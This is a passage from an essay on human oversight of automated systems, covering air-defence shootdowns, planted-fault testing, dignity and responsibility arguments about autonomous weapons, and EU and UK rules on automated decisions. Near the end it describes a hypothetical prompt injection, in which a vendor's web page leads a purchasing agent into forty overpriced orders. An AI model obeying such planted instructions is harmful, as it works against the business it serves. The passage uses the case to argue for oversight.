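Hawley traced the crews' mistakes to much earlier decisions. Army tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training didn't cover this. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Breaking Defense quotes him as calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on automatic mode, so he had a view to defend, but the Army's own inquiry also criticised the standard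 of training.

*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on the software. It argues that the malfunction came from a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. This fits much of Hawley's account. Better software might have classified the aircraft correctly, and a better-informed crew might have caught the software's mistake.

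### Other air-defence failures

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, and that in some situations human control had become meaningless. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak, and the situation around them, and that they can scrutinise the system's choices.

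An Iranian crew lacked much of this in January 2020, when it shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. The crew expected cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Iranian officials said the operator had tried to ask his superiors for permission but couldn't get through. The airliner's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor all suggested that it was not a missile, but the crew, working from a mobile launcher, apparently had no good picture of other traffic in the area.

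Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, so we can't tell from their cases how often operators prevent a disaster. The operators also weren't all merely watching a machine. Nobody has established whether the Iranian system was in automatic mode, and Bode and Watts think the evidence points to manual. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew disregarded correct information from their instruments, and trusting it might have saved the passengers. The four cases are therefore better evidence about haste and poor information than about the effects of long quiet periods.

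Replacing supervision with approval also had drawbacks. Bode and Watts report that after the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the Air Force before they could fire. Hawley thought this took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond.

### What a record without interventions proves

Suppose an officer at the bank can pull refusal letters before they go out at night, and the log shows that she has let 1,000 through without pulling any. Her manager wants to know whether she is ready to intervene and has found nothing to correct, or has stopped looking.

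If one letter in 500 is faulty, and a ready officer catches 90% of faulty letters and never pulls a good one, her chance of pulling any given letter is 0.9/500, or 0.0018. Her chance of pulling none of the 1,000 is then (1 − 0.0018)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 17%. An inert officer, who never pulls anything, is certain to produce the same log, so she is about six times as likely to produce it as a ready officer.

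| Share of letters that are faulty | Chance of no interventions if she is ready | Chance if she is inert | Chance that she is ready, for a manager who began at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | 17% | 100% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 100% | 48% |

With the more accurate program, the log is almost no evidence either way. The manager would have to wait for 20,000 letters to learn as much about the officer as he could from 1,000 with the less accurate program. And under these assumptions, a log without interventions can only make him more suspicious of her.

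He might point out that no applicant has had a wrongful refusal either. If he is sure of that, there were no faulty letters among the 1,000, and a ready officer and an inert one would have left the same record, so he should go back to 50%. The clean record is some evidence that the program is accurate, but not that the officer could have corrected it. An army that has run a battery for ten years without an intervention or an accident is in the same position.

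A justified intervention is more informative, because it shows that the officer was paying attention at least once. But it doesn't show what share of faults she catches unless somebody also finds the ones she missed.

### Planted faults and drills

Planting faults, such as the false refusals that the bank could add to an officer's files, measures readiness directly. Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then notifies the screener that the weapon was fake. Evans and colleagues planted their mammograms in a similar way, and proposed making the practice part of routine quality checks. They gave the planted cases invented names and histories and kept them out of the official results. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

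Such a test needs many planted faults. The radiologists' 15 misses out of 50 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 19% to 44%. Each radiologist saw only about four of the planted cancers, far too few to assess anyone individually. A battery operator would have to stop 29 planted faults in a row before her commander could be 95% confident that she catches at least 90% of faults like those.

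Planting faults also changes how often the supervisor sees them. If one real action in 10,000 is faulty and the tester raises the rate to one in 100, the supervisor may get better at finding faults because they are no longer so rare. An army that tested her for a month and then stopped would overestimate how watchful she would be afterwards. It could keep planting faults indefinitely, which might also keep her alert. But the players in the baggage game found common items and overlooked very rare ones, so a supervisor who sees the same planted fault every day may learn to look for that fault and little else.

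Bainbridge thought that artificially raising the computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Telling the supervisor afterwards which faults were planted, as airports do, might limit the loss of trust.

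Planting faults at a working battery can be dangerous, because an operator busy with a fake airliner may not deal with a real missile. The army could run the test on her usual console, without warning, while another battery covers the area and her own launchers are disconnected. A scheduled session on a simulator is safer and easier to arrange, but she will expect something to happen, so it won't show whether she would notice a fault after six quiet hours.

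Drills can also measure the wrong skill. Patriot crews before 2003 practised fixed routines, and Hawley describes how they and their commanders mistook success in these drills for readiness to fight. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". Bainbridge accepted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but she wanted trainers to use unlikely faults that operators had not seen, to give them practice in working out what was wrong.

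The Army knew before the invasion that the Patriot's computer misclassified some tracks, so it could have run a drill in which the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft with a silent transponder. A crew that had no identification codes or data link and was not used to waiting before firing would probably have failed, and its commanders would have learned of the problem before a crew encountered a real Tornado.

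## Does human judgment matter apart from its results?

Drills and planted faults can show how many of a machine's mistakes a person catches. Suppose tests show that the machine gets 1% of its decisions wrong, a human judge working alone gets 2% wrong, and when the judge reviews the machine's decisions, 1% are still wrong. Here a mistake in war means any attack that kills a person whom the law protects, and a mistake at the bank means any refusal of an applicant who would have repaid.

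The judge could leave the total number of mistakes at ten in two ways. She might confirm whatever the machine proposes, in which case she isn't judging anything. Or she might correct four of its mistakes and add four of her own by overruling it when it was right. She is then judging, but she changes only who suffers from the mistakes.

An error rate doesn't show how mistakes are spread or how serious they are. The machine's ten mistakes might all fall on women back from parental leave, while the judge's twenty are scattered. Or the machine might hit buses when it errs, while the judge hits single cars. People who care only about results would want to know about both differences, and testers could measure them, so this comparison assumes that the mistakes are equally serious and equally spread.

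If a human judge no longer prevents mistakes, anyone who wanted her only for that purpose has no reason to keep requiring her. Asaro would still require her, because he thinks a machine's accuracy has no bearing on whether it may decide to kill. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) also opposes autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the rules of combat better than people do.

### The dignity argument

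Heyns asks whether a machine can choose targets as well as people do in the same situation, and then whether it should have the power of life and death even if it can. The test case settles only the first question. The second matters for enemy soldiers as well as civilians. The law lets an attacker kill an enemy soldier, but Heyns argues that the soldier keeps his other rights, including his right to dignity.

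Heyns argues that respecting people's dignity means taking each of them seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. In his view, a weapon that selects and kills people by itself treats them as objects to destroy. They can't make even a hopeless appeal to the enemy's humanity, because no human is deciding whether to kill them. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

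Asaro reaches the same conclusion by arguing that human judgment is part of what makes something a system of justice, so a machine could not replace the judge however well it performed. Heyns imagines a computer whose rulings lawyers can't tell from a human judge's. He thinks people still wouldn't accept justice from it, least of all a death sentence.

The courtroom comparison is stronger for the bank than for the battlefield. A judge hears the defendant and gives reasons, and a loan officer could do both for an applicant, but a soldier does neither for the man he shoots. Besides an accurate answer, the bank might owe the woman back from parental leave a person who listens to her objection and replies. The bank could provide that after refusing her the loan. Someone killed by mistake can't object afterwards, so if he is owed a person's attention, he must get it before the attack.

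Some states have taken up the dignity argument at the UN weapons talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting that argument first because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than arguments about performance. This helps campaigners, but it also means that no improvement in the machine could satisfy them. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in a paper on dignity and autonomous weapons, names Birnbacher, Pop and Saxton among the argument's critics.

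### Missiles and artillery

An artillery crew firing at coordinates twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people there, who have no more chance to plead for their lives than if a machine had made the decision to fire. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, armies have violated it for as long as they have used artillery this way.

Heyns accepts that in modern war a target often has no real chance of appealing to anyone. He replies that some hope of mercy has remained so far, and that autonomous weapons would remove it. This argument works well for a rifleman or a drone pilot, who can see the target and hold fire, but it is weak for the artillery crew, who can't decide to spare a particular person they can't see.

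Heyns's better reply is that a killing in war must pass two barriers. The attack must be lawful, and a human being must also think it necessary and warranted in that case. The artillery officer may know nothing about the men at the coordinates, but she has decided that shelling this position now is worth their deaths. Heyns argues that a fully autonomous weapon leaves only the legal barrier.

This reply requires only that someone decide on the attack, whereas the original argument required someone to consider each victim. A commander who sends a weapon to circle above a road can say that she decided on an attack, so Heyns needs to explain why her decision is too general. He thinks a decision might be specific enough if a person identifies an enemy commander inside a building and sends in a weapon that recognises and attacks only him, soon after launch. In that case a person has chosen the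 victim, even though a machine finds him.

But Heyns can also foresee meaningful human control where people only program the machine and can override it, as long as events move slowly enough for them to actually use the override. A soldier could then die without anyone having considered him, because the supervisor saw no reason to step in. If a weapon without a supervisor fails to respect him as an irreplaceable individual, it is hard to see how this one does. So the dignity argument supports requiring a person to judge each killing only in Asaro's stricter version, which is harder to reconcile with the use of artillery.

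A defender could accept the comparison and say that artillery also falls short. Heyns describes a gradual loss of personal contact, with remotely piloted drones as one step and autonomous weapons as the next. On this view, the example of the gunners is a reason to regret old weapons and does not justify new ones. This position is consistent, but it turns a firm line into a matter of degree, so states would have to decide how much distance is too much.

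Critics also say that who launched the missile makes no difference to a dead man. Heyns answers that the prospect of dying by a machine's decision affects the dignity of everyone who lives with that prospect. He points out that international law forbids some methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it permits the death penalty. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the missile and the death are the same whether a person or a machine launches it.

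### Do fewer wrongful deaths also respect dignity?

Suppose an army has to choose between the machine and the judge working alone, and in 1,000 attacks the judge makes ten more mistakes than the machine. The people who die in those ten attacks have dignity too, and their families could fairly ask why they had to die so that enemy soldiers would be killed by a human decision. Heyns raises a version of this objection to his own view when he asks whether human rights lawyers are really willing to give up technology that saves lives for something as vague as dignity.

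He answers that human rights law does not always require the safest option. It bans torture even when torture might save lives, and it limits mass surveillance even when more surveillance would uncover plots. He also cites a 2006 ruling by the German Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board.

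The ruling shows that a court can put dignity ahead of the number of lives saved. It is much weaker evidence that dignity requires a human decision, because the law would have given the decision to a human minister, who could have considered the particular aircraft. The torture comparison has a similar weakness. Torture inflicts a terrible harm that the prisoner would not otherwise suffer. If an enemy soldier is a lawful target and the army will attack him anyway, letting a machine decide changes how he comes to be killed but does not make him more likely to die.

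Asaro's proposal to use the machine as an adviser would avoid much of the conflict. In the test case, the judge and machine together make ten mistakes, the same as the machine alone, so the army gets its human decision without any extra wrongful deaths. It only needs more time and money for wages. The conflict returns if the judge raises the error rate. At 1.5%, for example, five more attacks in every 1,000 would kill protected people. Asaro's principle sets no limit on these extra deaths. Heyns writes that people must compare all the advantages and disadvantages, including the effect on a dignified life, but he doesn't say how many deaths would be too many.

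Some replies to this objection still concern results, but ones that the error rate leaves out. Heyns argues that a machine built to use all the force the law allows would kill people whom a human might have spared. If the judge spared thirty lawful targets in every 1,000 attacks, thirty more people would be alive, but sparing them would not count as correcting mistakes. Heyns also admits that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear and revenge, and which effect is larger is a factual question.

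He also worries that, in the long run, societies that leave the killing to machines may have less reason to avoid war, because nobody has to live with having killed. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, and that authorisation and routine then wear away moral restraint. These are serious predictions, but an army could in principle have a very accurate weapon and a population that hated using it. Once we know how often people show mercy and whether wars become more common, the part of the dignity argument that remains is the claim that a killing wrongs its victim if no person decided on it, which no experiment could confirm or refute.

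### The responsibility gap

The machine still makes ten mistakes in 1,000, and somebody will ask who is to blame for them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. He argued that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of a learning machine may lack both, so it can cause harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for.

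Robert Sparrow, another founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He considered who might answer for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, and ruled out each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine what it chooses.
- The commander ordered its use, but she did not choose the target and may have been unable to foresee the choice.
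- The machine made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Heyns adds that under human rights law, an unlawful killing violates the right to life, and so does a state's failure to provide accountability for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that states at the UN talks generally agree that autonomous weapons could cause serious harms for which no human would be held accountable.

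The test case weakens one premise of the argument. Nobody can predict which attacks will go wrong, but everyone knows that about ten in 1,000 will. The commander who launches the weapon has therefore accepted a risk whose size she knows, unlike someone whose machine does something nobody had imagined.

### Can a judge close the gap?

The most direct solution is to have a person decide on each attack, so that she can be held responsible for it. This works if she has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. An officer who overrules the machine and kills a surrendering soldier is responsible in the same way as any other officer who makes that mistake.

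It does not work for a person who only confirms the machine's choices. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, such a person, as the nearest human operator, may take the blame even though she had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

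One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps supplying it. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

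The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how the rules for certifying a machine can leave only the person to blame. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had started replacing that kind of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it hands over control with the specified time to spare. By that definition it had not malfunctioned, although decades of research had shown that people cope badly with sudden handovers.

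Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. The driver was hardly blameless, since she may have been watching a television programme. But Elish argues that attention settled on her and moved away from the people who had disabled the automatic braking and given her a job that people do badly.

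Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. By the time the public heard about them, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks the delay helped protect the operators, because operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to explain a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She is also writing about public blame rather than legal liability.

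In the test case, a judge who signs everything is very likely to become a crumple zone. Ten times in 1,000, her name will be on a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching. The army will have someone to blame, but the wrong person, and it may then have less reason to repair the machine. That is arguably worse than having nobody to blame. A judge who corrects four mistakes and makes four others can fairly be held responsible for the four she made. Her responsibility for the six she missed depends on whether she could have seen what was wrong.

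### Commanders and designers

Another answer is that the gap never existed, because people further from the action are responsible. A commander who understands the weapon and knows that she must answer for it meets the tracing condition, so she can't say that it surprised her. Trabucco's questions about developers and campaign planners, in the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, also suggest this answer. Heyns accepts that people at the outer edges of a decision can share the blame according to how much control each had, though he warns that making everyone responsible in effect leaves no one responsible.

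This answer works well for reckless and dishonest people. A manufacturer who hid the error rate is to blame for what follows, as is a commander who used a desert-tested weapon in a city. But suppose a civilian dies in one of the ten bad attacks even though the manufacturer was honest, the commander was careful, and no available method made fewer mistakes. The commander is responsible for taking a 1% risk, which may have been the right thing to do, but she never chose to kill that civilian.

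She can still be answerable without being guilty. She can explain why she used the weapon, help investigators find out what went wrong, and stop using it until the fault is fixed. Her government can pay compensation. For the victim's family, that may be worth more than a conviction, or it may not be enough. Someone who thinks every wrongful death requires a guilty person will say the gap is still open.

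A human judge wouldn't always close it either. Some of her twenty mistakes would be careless, but others would be ones a careful person could reasonably make in bad light. Soldiers already make such mistakes, and a fair court doesn't convict them for it.

### Can people tolerate some gaps?

That suggests a third answer, which is to accept that some harms are nobody's fault. A bridge may collapse in a storm stronger than any engineer could reasonably have planned for, and a patient may die from a rare side effect of a vaccine that saves thousands. People investigate, compensate the victims and improve the design, but they don't return to a more dangerous bridge to make its failures easier to blame on someone. Likewise, it would be strange to choose twenty wrongful deaths over ten to have more people to punish.

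The vaccine comparison is limited because the patient agreed to the injection and stood to benefit from it, while a civilian under an autonomous weapon did neither. The army that chose the weapon gets most of the advantage. Armies and manufacturers also have an interest in gaps in responsibility, since a commander could avoid blame by pointing to a machine's unpredictability. Asaro thinks that deliberately designing a system without responsible agents is itself unethical. Heyns fears that battlefield errors would prompt calls for technical improvements instead of human accountability.

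Because of these worries, a gap should be tolerated only after someone has shown that it doesn't come from avoidable ignorance, and only if the state has to investigate and pay. Under those conditions, the responsibility gap is a weak reason to require a human judge who doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Commanders and designers can answer for the risk they chose, and any remaining harm is much like the blameless accidents that people accept elsewhere. Sparrow would disagree, because he holds that war requires someone to be responsible for each death in a way that building bridges and giving vaccines do not.

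### Is "meaningful human control" the right demand?

Some critics doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" is helpful. Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Oxford, calls for reconsidering the idea in "Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'", a chapter of Jan Maarten Schraagen's collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, states have failed to agree on common rules in large part because they insist on using the phrase to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

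The test case partly supports these doubts. People want human control to prevent mistakes, to treat the victims as persons and to have someone who can answer for the outcome. An arrangement may serve one of these aims well and another badly. A judge who corrects four mistakes and makes four new ones gives each target a person's attention but saves no lives on balance. A well-tested weapon under an informed commander may save lives and leave someone answerable, but no one will have considered the people it kills as individuals. A state that promises "meaningful human control" has not specified which of these aims it will meet.

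### If everyone agreed on the facts

Better evidence could settle some of the reasons for requiring a judge, but not all of them.

| Reason for requiring the judge | Could facts about performance settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| She catches the machine's mistakes | Yes, and in the test case they count against her |
| She may spare people whom the law allows her to kill | Yes, if somebody also counts the people soldiers kill out of fear or revenge |
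| Without her, killing and war become too easy | In principle, but it might take decades |
| A killing wrongs its victim unless a person decided on it | No |
| Every wrongful death needs someone who deserves the blame | No |

People who agreed on every figure could therefore still disagree about whether the enemy soldier has grounds to complain that a machine chose to kill him. If he does, they would have to decide how specific the human decision must be, since artillery officers decide on a position and Asaro wants a decision on each use of force. They would also have to decide how many additional wrongful deaths a human decision is worth. The test case avoids that question by assuming that the human judge causes no additional wrongful deaths, though a real judge might.

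The disagreement would shrink most where the target is not a person. A missile is not owed a considered decision, so the dignity argument would give little reason to keep an operator at the air-defence battery's console if the battery made fewer mistakes without her. Someone would still have to answer to the victims' families if it shot down an airliner.

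## Rules that require a separate judgment only for some actions

If a soldier or a loan applicant is owed a considered decision but a missile is not, a single rule for every action will be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise most attempts to define meaningful human control over weapons for this reason. A rule that a person must choose every target would make armies give up rocket defences that hardly anyone objects to. A rule that required only good planning would let a commander release a weapon among civilians and leave it to find its own targets.

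### A strict default with agreed exceptions

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a person choose each target, as at levels 1 and 2 of Sharkey's scale. States could then agree on exceptions and write them as "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part would set the minimum human control the law accepts in those conditions. For example, if a weapon only shoots down incoming missiles and no civilian aircraft fly nearby, then an operator must supervise it and be able to override it.

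The mission matters partly because people may already have decided what to attack. When planners have mapped a set of bridges and decided to destroy them, a program could pick the next bridge and a person would only have to approve it (level 3). A weapon that defends an occupied base could run under a supervisor with a veto (level 4). Amoroso and Tamburrini later narrowed that exception to weapons that defend only against objects.

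Where a weapon is used determines what else it could hit. On the high seas or in an empty desert, level 3 might be enough even for targets that nobody had planned to attack, if a person confirms there are no civilians around. Armed forces sometimes sort weapons this way already. An early version of Brimstone, a British missile, could only search for targets by itself. That did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let people choose its targets with a laser.

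The way a weapon works can count against an exception. Weapons that loiter, learn how to make decisions or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat each of these features as a compelling reason to return to levels 1 and 2. So the weapon that circles above a road for six hours would need a person to choose each truck it attacks.

The air-defence battery would probably qualify for the exception over an empty sea, but might not beneath a busy air route. A ship carrying such a battery can sail from open ocean into a crowded strait in an afternoon, so somebody has to notice that the exception no longer applies and change the battery's mode.

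The default is the most cautious part of the proposal. If an army builds a kind of weapon that nobody foresaw, it can't reduce human control until other states agree, whereas a list of prohibitions would let it use anything missing from the list. But a few objecting states could block a sensible exception. Sharkey would also reject the exceptions at level 3 because of automation bias.

### Criteria for sorting actions

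Criteria based on mission and place suit weapons, but other systems need more general ones, such as reversibility. If people can undo an action's effects, and not only the action itself, they can check it afterwards and repair any mistake. The bank can't do this for an applicant who has already lost the house.

An action can deserve a review even when there is no time for one. An interception by an air-defense battery is equally serious whether the deadline is ten seconds or ten minutes. When time is too short for a review, people can either exempt the action and rely on other controls, such as operating limits, or forbid the system to take it. An exemption is easier to defend for the battery than for a bank that promises loan decisions in thirty seconds, because the bank chose its deadline.

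Some people think that anyone who stands to lose a home or a life is owed another person's attention, so to them the effect on a person matters even when the machine is accurate. The effect also separates serious decisions from trivial ones, such as film recommendations, which no officer needs to review.

Unfamiliar cases are a reason for review because nobody has tested the system on them. But the system itself often has to detect that a case is unfamiliar, and it may be confidently wrong, as the bank's program might be about a payroll failure. A simple test that doesn't depend on the system's confidence, such as whether a payment is the first to a particular account, is harder to get wrong.

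A review is more useful if the reviewer has information the system lacks. An officer who phones the applicant, for example, can learn why her income fell, which the score alone doesn't show. If the reviewer has no independent information, the money for the review might be better spent on a second radar or a better application form.

These criteria can conflict. Shooting down an aircraft is irreversible and could kill hundreds of people, which is a strong reason for review. But there may be no time for it, and the operator may have no information that the computer lacks.

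### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can combine most of the criteria. Suppose that a review costs 5 units, the system makes an error in 1% of its actions, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. If an error costs *L* units, reviewing an action saves 0.01 × 0.8 × *L*, or 0.008*L*, on average. Review pays when 0.008*L* is more than 5, which means when an error costs more than 625. In general, it pays when

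*cost of an error > cost of a review ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)*

Reversibility reduces the loss from an error. Novelty raises the error rate, and at a rate of 10%, review is worthwhile once the loss from an error exceeds 62.5. Independent information raises the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If she has no time to review, she catches none, and asking her isn't worthwhile however large the loss. If she catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, the loss from an error has to be about 3,700 before review is worthwhile.

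Reviewers also block some good actions. If they block 5% of good actions, and each wrongful block costs 100 units, the average cost of a review rises by 4.95 units. An error would then have to cost about 1,244 units for review to be worthwhile, almost twice as much as before.

The calculation goes wrong if one mistake leads to many. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer, with a limit of 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. It overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees on each order, but by as much as 333,000 rupees in total. Calculating the value of each check separately would underestimate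 the value of checking the first order, which could prevent the later overpayments too.

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a cost model in which an unreviewed action does more harm when other actions also go unreviewed. At the rate they assume harm spreads, if the expected harm from an unreviewed action on its own is 30% of the cost of a review, total cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed. If that harm is 80% of the cost of a review, the best share falls to 8%, and once the harm exceeds the cost, people should review everything. The model assumes that a review prevents all the harm, and they acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters.

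People who value judgment in itself will object that these calculations value a review only for the harm it prevents. If the error rate fell to one in a million, the simple rule would require a review only when an error caused more than 6.25 million units of harm. Adding a value for the judgment itself would make the rule require more reviews, but a large enough saving would still outweigh a person's claim to a human decision, and Asaro doesn't accept that trade-off.

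The rule also doesn't specify whose costs to count. Suppose a mistaken mortgage refusal costs the bank $800 in lost profit and the applicant $20,000. At the original error and detection rates, a $10 review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $1,250. The bank would therefore skip the review if it counted only its own loss, but not if it also counted the applicant's.

### Oversight in the EU AI Act

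The law sometimes decides which actions need a review. The EU AI Act has a general requirement for high-risk systems, which include programs for credit assessment, and a stricter one for some kinds of biometric identification. The general requirement, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

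This is close to a legal definition of a supervisor ready to intervene. An officer at the bank could meet it without considering a particular refusal. Oversight must also be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator might therefore argue that some systems need a person to review every decision, but the general requirement doesn't identify those systems.

The stricter requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because an incorrect match has significant consequences. Under the preamble, the two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the system's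 operator.

Several of the sorting criteria support this requirement. A wrong match can seriously harm a person, and the reviewers may be able to compare the images themselves instead of relying on the software's answer. Checking separately also matters, because a reviewer who already knows a colleague's answer may just repeat it.

But the two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas might lead to an arrest or a deportation, so some of the people with the most to lose may go without the extra protection. The Act makes general oversight the default and strict control the exception, the reverse of Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach.

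These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. For high-risk systems inside products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

### Automated decisions about individuals

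The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts automated decisions mainly according to their effect on a person. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The National Law Review describes this as a prohibition with exceptions, such as when the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract.

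An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the answer and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay, and a bank used the score to decide on a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that Article 22 covers refusals of credit or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the case depended on whether a score could itself be a decision.

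The court held that a credit score could itself count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges feared a gap in protection if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision.

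So the court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who took the last step. By the same reasoning, a loan officer's signature would not prove that a person had made the decision. But a high rate of refusals doesn't prove that nobody thought about them, because if the scores were accurate, a careful officer would also refuse most people with low ones.

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. That version essentially prohibited automated decision-making by default, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Rules from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally make such decisions, but if the effects are significant, they must tell the person and let them make representations, contest the decision and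 obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, proposes a strict reading of this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, meaningful involvement requires a trained person with the authority to change the outcome to consider the relevant data for every decision before the organisation applies it, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before the system makes a decision about a particular person.

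This is close to what Asaro means by a human judgment. But the bank can fail the test and still let its program refuse loans, as long as it provides the safeguards. A person might look at the case of the woman back from parental leave only after the program has refused her. British law therefore uses the test mainly to determine who gets the safeguards, and doesn't generally require a human judgment on each decision.

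The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. The bank would have a weak case for claiming that refusing everyone whose income fell by a third is such a rule, because the ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Still, the exclusion could favour crude rules over programs that consider more of a person's circumstances.

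The Act requires less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Those decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process in which an officer could have intervened but never looked at the decision would pass this test, though not the ICO's. Law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

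The ICO took comments on its draft guidance (ICO, 2026) until 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

| Provision | Must a person judge each decision beforehand? | Date of application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general oversight | No | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people must, with possible exemptions for police and border authorities | 2 December 2027 |
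| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | 25 May 2018 |
| UK, most significant decisions | No, but without it the safeguards apply | 5 February 2026 |
| UK, significant decisions that use sensitive data | Yes, unless an exception applies | 5 February 2026 |
| UK, intelligence services | No, the opportunity to intervene is enough | 5 February 2026 |

### Sorting an AI agent's actions

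The user of an AI agent could apply the same criteria to its work. The arrangements below are one way to do it.

| Action | Can the user undo the effects? | What might the user know that the agent doesn't? | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a draft that has saved versions | Yes | Little | Let the agent work and read the finished draft |
| Delete files that have no backup | No | Which copy is the only signed one | Ask first |
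| Email a customer | Not once the customer has read it | That the deal is off | Ask first, or hold the email for a while |
| Pay a regular supplier the usual amount | Sometimes | Little | Let the agent pay, up to a weekly total |
| Pay an unfamiliar account | Rarely | Whether the supplier has really changed banks | Ask first, and telephone the supplier |
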